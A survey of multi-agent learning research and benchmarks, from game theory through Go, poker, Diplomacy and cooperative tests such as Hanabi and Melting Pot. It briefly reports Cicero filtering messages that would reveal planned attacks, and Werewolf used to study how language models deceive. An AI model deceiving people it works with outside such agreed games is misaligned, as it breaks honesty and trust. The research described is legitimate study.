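Multi-agent researchers also had their own meetings, beginning in 1980 with workshops on distributed AI, the study of how several programs can divide up a problem or negotiate over it. An international conference on multi-agent systems started in 1995, and one on autonomous agents in 1997, where the founders of RoboCup presented their project. In 2002 the two conferences merged with a series of workshops on agent theories to form the conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS).

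Game theorists had studied learning among several players for even longer. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) trace the subject back to 1951 and estimate that it had produced hundreds of articles, if not thousands. The groups often used different words for the same things. Besides the two names for Markov games, a shared-reward game was also called a "team" or "common-payoff" game, and some game theorists called the whole subject "interactive learning". A machine learning student who searched for one term could easily miss work published under another.

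The subject was therefore marginal only in mainstream machine learning, and even there some work appeared. Littman presented his 1994 paper at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. As a rough guide to where such work was published, the reference list in Shoham and colleagues includes 12 papers on games or multiple agents from ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS), another main conference, and three from AAMAS. AAMAS was only a few years old, so the comparison favours the older conferences. The list also reflects what three Stanford researchers chose to cite, and it cannot show what share of ICML and NIPS papers involved more than one agent.

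They also note that multi-agent learning had only recently become popular in AI. Single-agent learning already had thousands of articles and many books. As late as 2003, they write, one could still describe the AI literature on multi-agent learning by listing the relevant articles. By 2006 there were too many to list, and the leading conferences routinely published such work.

### Five questions about learning together

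Shoham and colleagues thought that this growing literature lacked a clear purpose. Researchers would propose a learning method and prove that it converged to an equilibrium, without explaining why anyone should want that. In 2007 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published their article with replies from other researchers. They distinguished five research agendas, each with its own standard of success:

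| Agenda | What researchers want to know |
|---|---|
| Computational | Can a learning method calculate an equilibrium or another property of a game? |
| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn when others are learning too? |
| Normative | Which learning methods are in equilibrium with each other? |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should a designer make several controllers learn to run one system together? |
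| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent learn in order to earn a high reward among other agents? |

A method can succeed on one agenda and fail on another. For example, the equilibrium strategy in rock, paper, scissors is safe but would not win a tournament. Shoham and colleagues mention the 2005 world championship in Toronto, which had 495 entrants. The winner, a lawyer, said he had tried to read his opponents' minds.

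They use a small game to show why learning from a responsive partner differs from learning in a fixed environment:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player earns one point more with Down than with Up, whichever column the other player chooses. But if the row player keeps choosing Down, an attentive column player will learn to choose Left, and the row player will score 2 and the column player 1. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player will learn to choose Right, and they will score 3 and 2. By accepting a smaller reward at first, the row player teaches the column player to make a choice that benefits both. Shoham and colleagues concluded that researchers had no prior reason to expect successful single-agent methods to work with several agents.

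A popular standard called no-regret learning leaves out this kind of teaching. Regret is the gap between what a player earned and what its best single action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns the most against any fixed list of moves, so the standard favours constant defection. But Tit for Tat responds to its opponent's moves. Over 200 moves against it, constant defection earns 5 + 199 × 1 = 204 points and constant cooperation earns 600. The regret calculation treats the opponent's moves as fixed, like those of the recorded traveller in DARPA's flight tests.

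Shoham and colleagues also noticed that most results concerned only two agents, usually using the same method. They asked whether this was for "technical convenience" or because other cases were somehow less relevant. They proposed that a method should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, perform well with copies of itself, and guarantee a minimum reward against anyone else. They compared their methods with rivals on GAMUT, a public collection of games, but had to program the rivals themselves. They also wanted a public collection of learning algorithms.

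Stone agreed that the field needed clearer goals, but thought that the five agendas relied too much on game theory. Robot soccer can in principle be described as a formal game, but he saw little hope of finding an equilibrium for 22 players who each make ten decisions a second. He was also less willing to give up on single-agent methods, which he thought might be a useful first attempt even when their assumptions fail. He doubted even the evidence from auctions, often cited as a success for game theory. Theorists had helped to design the US government's sales of radio frequencies, but they had simplified the problem, and bidders had repeatedly found ways to exploit the rules. Stone thought that each complex problem needed its own approach, and that it was still open how, "and perhaps whether", multi-agent learning could be useful in such domains.

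## Go, poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy

Stone's question got a partial answer between 2016 and 2022, when multi-agent learning produced some of the best-known results in AI. The six programs below all learned partly by playing against copies of themselves, and all matched or beat strong human players. They are an obvious objection to the idea that machine learning left out the second agent, because these games require at least two players.

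| Program | Developer | Game | Players | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Google DeepMind | Go | 2 | Beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, 4–1 |
| Libratus (2017) | Carnegie Mellon | Poker | 2 | Beat four professionals over 120,000 hands |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | OpenAI | Dota 2 | 2 teams of 5 | Beat OG, the world champions, 2–0 |
| AlphaStar (2019) | Google DeepMind | StarCraft II | 2 | Ranked above 99.8% of rated human players |
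| Pluribus (2019) | Carnegie Mellon and Facebook | Poker | 6 | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands |
| Cicero (2022) | Meta | Diplomacy | 7 | Scored twice the average of its human opponents |

Only six-player poker and Diplomacy have more than two sides. Dota 2 has ten players, but the five on each team have the same goal, and OpenAI's five could share information freely. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) therefore counts it as a two-player zero-sum game.

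### Learning to beat one opponent

One of AlphaGo's neural networks first learned to predict the moves in games between human experts, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations. When it played Lee, the search ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips.

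StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games in which players act continuously and see only part of the map. For *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI began with one-against-one games and later moved to full teams. Copies of a single network controlled a team's five heroes. To make them cooperate, OpenAI gradually replaced each hero's own reward with the average for its team.

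AlphaStar first imitated human players and then trained in a league of agents, some of which were rewarded for finding weaknesses in the main agents. DeepMind added these because plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as in Vinitsky's rock, paper, scissors example.

### Why two-player zero-sum games suit a benchmark

Brown and Sandholm point out that the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all tried to approximate a Nash equilibrium. None of them worked by detecting an opponent's weaknesses. To see why they didn't need to, let u(σ, τ) be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy σ against an opponent who uses strategy τ. The most that the player can guarantee is the minimax value:

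v = max over σ of [ min over τ of u(σ, τ) ]

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the opponent can also hold the player down to exactly v. A perfect strategy therefore has a known standard to meet, and the shortfall of any other strategy is its exploitability:

exploitability of σ = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

In rock, paper, scissors v is 0. The table shows what three strategies earn on average against each fixed move:

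| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 30%, paper 30%, scissors 40% | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random a third of the time doesn't need to predict the opponent, but can't expect to win either. In poker, even tying with an equilibrium player is hard, because the equilibrium player profits from the opponent's mistakes without having to identify them.

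This suits a benchmark well, because the target is fixed in advance, as it is in a single-agent environment, and one number measures the distance from it regardless of who else has entered. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, gave a related reason for testing Libratus on the two-player game. With only two players, nobody can collude and no bad player can cause "a mediocre player to shine", so the match has a clear winner. Axelrod's first tournament, which had two kingmakers, lacked this protection.

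Libratus and Pluribus both calculated their strategies by counterfactual regret minimisation. After a simulated hand, the program works out how much more each alternative action would have earned, and adds the difference to a running total for that action, its regret. It then chooses actions in proportion to their regrets, ignoring any that are negative:

probability of action a = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b), summing over every action b

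Here R⁺ is the regret if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program plays rock and its copy plays paper. Rock earned −1, while paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. In the next round the program plays paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. Its strategy keeps shifting as the copy responds, but its average strategy over all rounds approaches one third for each move. The same method provably finds an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game.

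Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to work through. Libratus first solved a smaller game that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical. During play, it computed a more detailed strategy for the part of the game it had reached. It also used the professionals' bets to decide which gaps in its original strategy to fill, but it did not build a model of the professionals in order to exploit them.

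The match took place in Pittsburgh in January 2017 and lasted 20 days. Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual rate at about 5. Carnegie Mellon University reported that Libratus finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips.

### Elo ratings and a Go program's blind spot

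Calculating exploitability exactly means finding the best possible reply to a strategy, which nobody can do for full-size Go or StarCraft. Researchers usually rely on Elo ratings instead, a system from chess that dates from 1961. Each player has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 200-point lead in Elo rating gives a player a 76% chance of winning. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes the rating as a measure of relative skill within a given pool of players, so it can change when the pool does.

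The formula also assumes that two players' odds against each other follow from their odds against a third. If A beats B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If B beats C at the same odds, the formula predicts that A beats C at 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If C instead beats A 80% of the time, no set of ratings can describe all three results, and Elo would rate the players equal and predict 50% for every match. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives the exact condition under which Elo works. For three players, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must multiply to 1. Here they multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

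Duplicate entries distort the ratings further, because Elo in effect averages over everyone in the pool. If a second copy of C enters, then B, which beats C, moves to the top even though no program plays any differently. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes giving each player extra numbers that describe how its style fares against other styles. Such cycles are common enough to matter, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites examples from StarCraft II and Dota 2.

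A program can also have a high rating despite a serious weakness if nobody in the pool knows how to exploit it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a Go program far above human level, and it won more than 97% of its games. The opponent did not play Go well in the ordinary sense, but it tricked KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer, and it also worked on other superhuman Go programs.

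If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 97% loss rate gives KataGo an average of −0.94. The value of Go is 0 when the players take turns going first, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. Further training against the attack did not remove this weakness. Littman's Q-learning soccer policies had the same weakness.

Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that human players had also learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs as they gained experience against them. They suggested this may have been because neither training method was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Approximate self-play can therefore produce a program that beats almost everyone but is still far from the unbeatable strategy in the theory.

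### A third player

With three or more players, even a correctly calculated equilibrium may be of little use. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. If three players choose hours on a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 form one equilibrium, and 1, 5 and 9 form another. A player who calculates the first and takes 12 ends up next to a player who calculates the second and takes 1, though neither has made a mistake. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

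Brown and Sandholm concluded that game theory offered no convincing goal for six-player poker, so they aimed to build a program that consistently beat elite professionals. This changed the standard of success from a property of the game to a result against particular people.

The method changed much less. Pluribus calculated its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself for eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During a hand, it searched a few moves ahead and assumed each player could then play the rest of the hand in any of four ways. One was the basic strategy, and the other three were versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. Pluribus therefore didn't depend on a single prediction of how the others would play, but it never adapted to its opponents' habits.

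In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was profitable. A two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Pluribus was the stronger player, but how much stronger is uncertain.

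Self-play's success in six-player poker may not carry over to games like Diplomacy, which give players many opportunities to cooperate. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, suggest that self-play may have been enough in poker because players there have few such opportunities.

### Allies who expect human play

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players move armies and fleets, and whoever controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. One player's unit can support another player's attack, so everyone needs allies. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, and the rules allow them to break their promises.

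In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, to play Diplomacy without messages, using only self-play and no human games. DORA became superhuman in a two-player variant, France against Austria. They then trained it on the full seven-player game and tested it in games with programs that had learned from human play. One of these human-like programs did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did poorly against six human-like programs.

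As in the driving game, DORA had probably learned one workable set of conventions and the human-like programs another. The score in this experiment came from a rule called sum of squares. If the players agree to a draw, each receives

Cᵢ² / Σ Cⱼ²

where Cᵢ is the number of centres that player i controls. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would receive 59%, 33% and 8%. The game is still zero-sum across all seven players, since their shares always add up to 100%, but any two of them can gain together at the expense of the rest.

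The remedy, which *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) develops, was to penalise the program for straying from human play. Wang and Rahmani's group later did much the same with its simulated drivers. Cicero's planner assumes that each player i chooses a policy π that maximises

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

The first term is the expected score. In the second, τ is a policy learned by imitating people, KL measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected score.

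Suppose people in some position support their ally 90% of the time and betray it 10% of the time, and that support is worth 0.5 and betrayal 0.6. With λ = 1, the formula predicts betrayal 11% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.1 it predicts 23%, and with λ = 0.01 almost 100%. Cicero used a larger λ to predict other people's moves than to choose its own, so its own moves could depart further from human behaviour than the moves it predicted for others.

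Cicero also had to talk, using a language model trained on 40,408 online games that contained almost 13 million messages. The planner gave the model an "intent", meaning the moves Cicero planned to make and those it sought from the recipient, and the model wrote a message to match. Cicero's messages normally reflected the moves it planned at the time of writing. This made coordination easier but could reveal an attack to its victim, so a filter blocked messages that lowered Cicero's expected score. Other filters screened for nonsense and caught 83% of it in one small test.

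Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league that allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, who did not know that a program was in the game, and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equal players would average 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues think that the short turns helped to hide its mistakes, and that longer negotiations would be a harder test.

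### Language models take up the games

These games have since returned as benchmarks for general-purpose language models. In August 2025 Google and Kaggle, its data science site, opened Game Arena, where the models play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that models may have seen the answers to fixed tests during training, and that a test no longer separates models once they all score near 100%. A game gets harder as the opponents improve. *Werewolf Arena* (2024) had made a similar case, and also said that games need no human graders.

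Game Arena began with chess. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 won the opening knockout by beating Grok 4–0 in the final. The leaderboard uses an Elo-like rating from more than 40 games per pairing. This ranks the models against each other, so a high place does not mean strong chess. Google wrote at the time that specialised chess programs would beat every model on the list.

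In February 2026 Game Arena added two-player poker and Werewolf, a party game in which villagers talk and vote to find the werewolves hidden among them. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both chess and Werewolf at the time. The Werewolf ranking uses an "Equilibrium Rating". Ratings of this kind treat choosing which model to send into a match as a game in itself, and are designed so that entering the same model twice makes no difference.

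Werewolf has many players but only two sides. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a third, a Jester who wins by being voted out. The Jester won 60–70% of games, and the werewolves never won more than 20%. When GPT-4.1 played the werewolves, they voted the Jester out on the first day in 60–70% of games. Mittal argues that in the ordinary game every clue points to the same hidden side, so a model can do well without considering what each player wants. The sample is small, with 60 games across three models and two conditions.

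Poker contests between language models differ in what they rank. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against a single program that approximates an equilibrium and has beaten the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition. They adjusted the results for luck:

| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | −16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
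| Folds every hand | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, lost money twice as fast as a player who folds every hand. The best models of early 2026 had closed most of the gap. However, the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy and never adapts, so the test detects only moves that lose money against perfect play. Provost and colleagues compare this to rock, paper, scissors, where someone who always plays rock against an equilibrium player averages 0, the same as someone who plays perfectly. They found that the language models' bets revealed too much about their cards, a weakness that this opponent did not exploit but a clever one could.

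Softmax runs a poker ladder that measures exploitability directly, but only in two miniature games that a computer can solve exactly, one of which has three cards and a single round of betting. In other contests, a model's score depends on the other players. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at tables of ten, and GPT-5.2 came first. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write poker programs and entered them in a six-player tournament, which Claude 4 Sonnet won. That ranking reflects programming ability as well as poker skill. *Poker Arena* argues against single rankings and rates each model on nine separate skills.

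### Opponents as obstacles

Meta fairly called Cicero "a breakthrough in cooperative AI". Cicero had to infer what particular people believed and intended, and it could not have won without their help. It is the clearest counterexample to the claim that machine learning neglected interaction between agents. The other five programs also count against the broadest version of that claim. Self-play involves learning alongside another learner, and AlphaStar's league would have had no purpose if opponents never changed.

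But the other five could mostly treat other players as obstacles. A useful test is whether a program should play differently against a different opponent. An equilibrium player in a two-player zero-sum game doesn't need to, since its guarantee holds against everyone. Pluribus had no such guarantee but still used the same strategy against every opponent. OpenAI Five had teammates, but they were copies of itself. The Cicero team also wrote that earlier major successes had come in "purely adversarial environments" where communication has no value.

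The reason Game Arena has models play each other also fits this reading. Google wanted a test that models could not memorise or outgrow, and a strong opponent provides one even if nobody is interested in how models treat each other. Werewolf is a partial exception, because Kelly also presents it as a safe place to study how well models deceive and detect deception.

Two-player zero-sum games were a reasonable choice, because good play in them is defined by a theorem and a match has a clear winner. Cicero's developers gave up both advantages when they chose Diplomacy, and they had to find human opponents. Provost and colleagues say that such matches cost too much for smaller laboratories, and even their own automated test took 636 hours and cost $1,915 for one model. Researchers can't compare a new Diplomacy program with Cicero by testing it against the same 82 people, because those people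 have since learned that one of the players was a machine.

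## Benchmarks for cooperation: team StarCraft, Hanabi and Melting Pot

Cicero's developers recruited dozens of human players, which few laboratories can do. Other researchers had already built tests of cooperation that anyone could download. Three came out in 2019, using the video games StarCraft II and Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. All three are shared-reward games, so the players succeed or fail together.

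### A team with one reward

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) was meant to give research on teams a standard benchmark, as the Atari games had done for single agents. Most papers on cooperating agents used small problems that their own authors had made up, which made progress hard to measure. The benchmark, usually called SMAC, consists of 14 short battles in StarCraft II. AlphaStar used one controller for its whole army, but in SMAC each soldier has its own agent, which sees only what is near it. In one battle, six soldiers have to block a narrow passage so that 24 enemies can't surround them.

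All the agents on a team get the same reward, which by default depends on the damage done, the enemies killed and whether the team wins. Methods are scored by their win rate. During training, the learning method may use the whole map and everything the agents see, but in testing each agent must act only on its own view. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

Central training helps with a difficulty that a shared reward creates, which is that an agent can't tell whether its own moves contributed to a win. A method called VDN learns a value Qᵢ for each agent's possible actions and assumes that the team's value is the sum:

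Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

If the team's value is the sum of the agents' values, the total is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest value, and no agent needs to know what the others can see. QMIX, the best method in the first SMAC tests, replaces the sum with a more flexible function in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's.

SMAC has several learners, but it kept much of the Atari design. A hand-written program built into StarCraft controls the enemy army, just as the console controlled the second paddle in Pong. The teammates train together and are never tested with partners they didn't train with. One reason Samvelyan and colleagues gave for choosing cooperative problems is that they avoid the question of which opponents to test against. They also noted that many real systems have a single owner who can set one goal for all the parts, such as reducing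 traffic. For those systems, it is reasonable to test a team that trained together.

### Winning by the clock

SMAC also had a fault familiar to Atari researchers. Each battle started with the same units in the same places, and the enemy followed fixed rules, so a team might win by repeating a memorised list of moves.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents that saw only their own identity number and how many time steps had passed, so they couldn't see the enemy or each other. On some maps these agents won as often as agents with normal sight, and on others they won less often but still did well. There were only four maps on which they couldn't learn a good policy.

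The second version of the benchmark picks the soldiers and their starting positions at random for each battle. Blind agents failed on every map, and the best ordinary methods won very few of the battles of 20 soldiers against 23. An optional harder setting hides each enemy from everyone except the first agent to spot it, so teammates have to infer the enemy's position from one another's behaviour.

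With these changes, agents had to look at the battlefield, but they still trained with their teammates and fought a scripted enemy. Like "sticky actions" in Atari, the changes made the environment less predictable without adding an unfamiliar player.

### Six maps out of fourteen

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) from 2016 to 2022. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Published win rates for the algorithm QMIX on the same StarCraft map differed widely, even when the papers reported the same software version and length of training. By 2021 the best published win rates were close to 100% on most of the popular maps.

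Researchers also chose which maps to report. Gorsane and colleagues showed how much this could matter by reanalyzing data from the original SMAC experiments. Over all 14 maps, QMIX was better than VDN. But when they used only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection in the literature, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

Most of the recommended remedies, including the interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap, came from single-agent research. They carry over easily to a team with a shared reward because the team has only one return to track, like a single Atari player. If the agents had separate rewards, researchers would first have to decide whose return to count.

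Three years later, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reported that researchers still tested cooperative methods mainly on SMAC and Google Research Football, a simulated soccer game. In both, a learning team plays against programmed opponents. The paper compared leading methods on tasks with no opponents, such as moving a large box that two robots must push together. Many methods that had set records on the two popular games did worse on these tasks than standard older methods. This suggests that years of competing for records had partly produced methods that were good at beating particular programmed opponents.

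### How Hanabi players develop private codes

Hanabi tests whether players understand each other. The deck has cards in five colours with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team has to play each colour in order, starting from 1. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by pointing out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank. A perfect game scores 25, and a team that makes three wrong plays scores 0.

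The team starts with eight hints and regains one for each discard (at most 17 useful ones) and each completed colour (at most four that leave time for another hint), for a total of at most 29. That is too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team needs, so good players also infer meaning from which hint a teammate chooses. If someone tells you that one of your cards is red when red cards don't otherwise matter, you can guess that they want you to play it.

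Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed two tests in *The Hanabi Challenge*. The first was self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, and the best learned two-player agent scored 23.92. The second was to join unfamiliar teammates after watching ten of their games. To show how hard this would be, they paired ten agents from separate training runs of one method with each other, though these agents could not learn from sample games. Each agent scored at least 20 with its own copy, but scores fell sharply when it played with the others, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of the others.

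The agents had developed different codes. One used colour hints to tell its partner to discard the fourth card, while another used the choice of colour to show which card to play. Either code works well if both players know it. The reward depends only on the cards played, so training gives an agent no reason to prefer a code that a stranger could guess. Another type of agent, which remembered only the last move, learned nearly identical strategies in every run. Bard and colleagues thought that limited memory left these agents fewer codes to choose from.

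Researchers also tried pairing a learned agent with SmartBot, a strong hand-written program, but SmartBot crashed because its partner made moves that its code assumed nobody would make.

### Shuffling the colours

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a way to discourage private codes. They started from the fact that swapping Hanabi's colours leaves the game unchanged. If every blue card became red and every red card blue, the rules and the possible scores would be the same. A relabelling of this kind is a symmetry. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected score:

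maximise J(π₁, π₂)

Other-play looks for the pair with the highest average score when a random symmetry φ relabels the second player's world:

maximise E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], averaging over every φ

The program shuffles the colours separately for each player at the start of every training game. If one player uses "blue" to mean "discard your first card", the partner may see that hint as "red" in one game and "green" in the next, so the code fails and training discourages it. In the lever game, the same procedure leads both players to choose the lever with the 0.9 reward, because no symmetry can swap it with another.

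To measure the effect, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and paired every agent with every other. If J(i, j) is the average score of agents i and j, and there are S agents, the two measures are:

self-play score = (1/S) Σ J(i, i)

cross-play score = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ J(i, j), summing over all i ≠ j

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
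| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods would look nearly equal on a leaderboard of self-play scores, but their cross-play scores range from about 3 to 22. In card prediction, an extra exercise, an agent learns to predict whether its cards are safe to play or discard. This alone helped more than other-play did, perhaps because it taught agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints. Other-play can't remove every private code. One agent treated any colour hint as an instruction to play the fifth card, which works however the colours are shuffled.

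Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained by other-play and card prediction, and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The first agent scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons on the same deck, lower in three and the same in two. This is good evidence that it was the better partner, but does not show how much of the improvement came from other-play.

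The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents trained the same way with different random seeds. It still did badly with people, so success with such similar partners is weak evidence that an agent will play well with humans.

The human scores also depend on Hu and colleagues' decision to let a team keep its points after three wrong plays, when the official rules would give it 0. Teams made three wrong plays in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Under the official rules, the averages could have been at most 0.55 × 25 = 13.75 and 0.15 × 25 = 3.75, respectively.

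A strict test of other-play would pair agents from laboratories that had each written their own version of it. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) call this prohibitively expensive in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, so they imitated it by varying technical details of one program. They trained 176 agents in 22 versions to play another cooperative card game, Yokai, and dropped the 11 versions that played badly even with themselves. The remaining agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Testing agents with partners from the same version therefore seems adequate for other-play. But all the versions came from one team, and separate laboratories might differ in ways that the team didn't think to vary.

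### Human partners and their stand-ins

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked why programs trained without humans could beat human champions at Go but might make poor teammates for people. They explained that in a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In one of their examples, an agent that would score 3 points against perfect play gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. But in a shared-reward game, an agent that plays as if its partner were perfect would score 8 points with such a partner, and both players get only 1 when the human makes a mistake.

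They tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and earn 20 points for each dish they serve. Some of the five kitchens are so cramped that the cooks easily get in each other's way.

For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people and split them in half. They trained one program on each half to imitate the players, then used one imitator as a training partner and kept the other for testing. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test imitator. Agents trained with the first imitator did considerably better with the test imitator. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

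Carroll and colleagues kept the imitator fixed during training and treated its choices as part of the environment. Averaging over those choices turned the game into a single-agent problem, just as it turns a Markov game into a Markov decision process. Their agent learned to adapt to a person's moves by training with a partner that never learned to adapt to it.

Results in Overcooked also depend on which partners the researchers choose. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version with both onions and tomatoes, in which onion soup is more efficient to make. An agent trained with a pool of partners that cooked onions spoiled the soup of a person who wanted to use tomatoes. The pool included partners with many efficient ways of cooking onions, but none that avoided onions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*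 (2026) still reports scores on all five original kitchens.

In 2025 Hanabi got something close to a held-out test set of partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained human-like players on more than 147,000 games from a Hanabi website. They keep these players on their own server, as DARPA's organisers kept back recordings. Entrants get 3,079 human games to learn from, register their experiment in advance and play 1,000 test games. These are some of the first two-player results:

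| Method | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |

Off-belief learning, which trains agents not to read hidden meanings into a partner's earlier moves, ranked first in the two-player game and used no human games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training in Hanabi and played only 100 games. It did badly in the two-player game but had the highest average score of the methods entered in the three-player game, which did not include off-belief learning.

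Other-play's median score is well above its average because many games went well and others scored 0. One would expect this if a misunderstanding usually ruins the whole game.

The stand-ins are cheap and give everyone the same test. But all the recorded players followed one online community's conventions, so an agent could do well on this test and still confuse a family playing at home. Dizdarević and colleagues had also not yet tested their stand-ins with real people.

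### Melting Pot's unfamiliar players

Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, made playing with unfamiliar players the main part of the test. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues described it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Most of its games have mixed motives instead of shared rewards. One is a version of the river-cleaning game Cleanup, in which each player would rather eat apples while the others clean.

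Melting Pot separates a game from the other agents playing it. The game, including its map, rules and rewards, is called the substrate, and researchers may train their agents on it however they like. For the test, the organisers supply a background population of previously trained agents, which entrants may not train with. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and specifies how many players come from each group. The tested agents, called the focal population, may be the majority, with a few background agents as visitors, or may be the visitors themselves.

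The score is the average return of the tested agents:

score = (1/m) Σ Gᵢ, summing over the m tested agents

Gᵢ is the total reward of agent i. Suppose three tested agents join four background players in Cleanup and collect 60, 30 and 0 apples. Their score is the average, 30, regardless of how many apples the other four collect. Averaging prevents a method from scoring well just because one of its agents took apples from the others.

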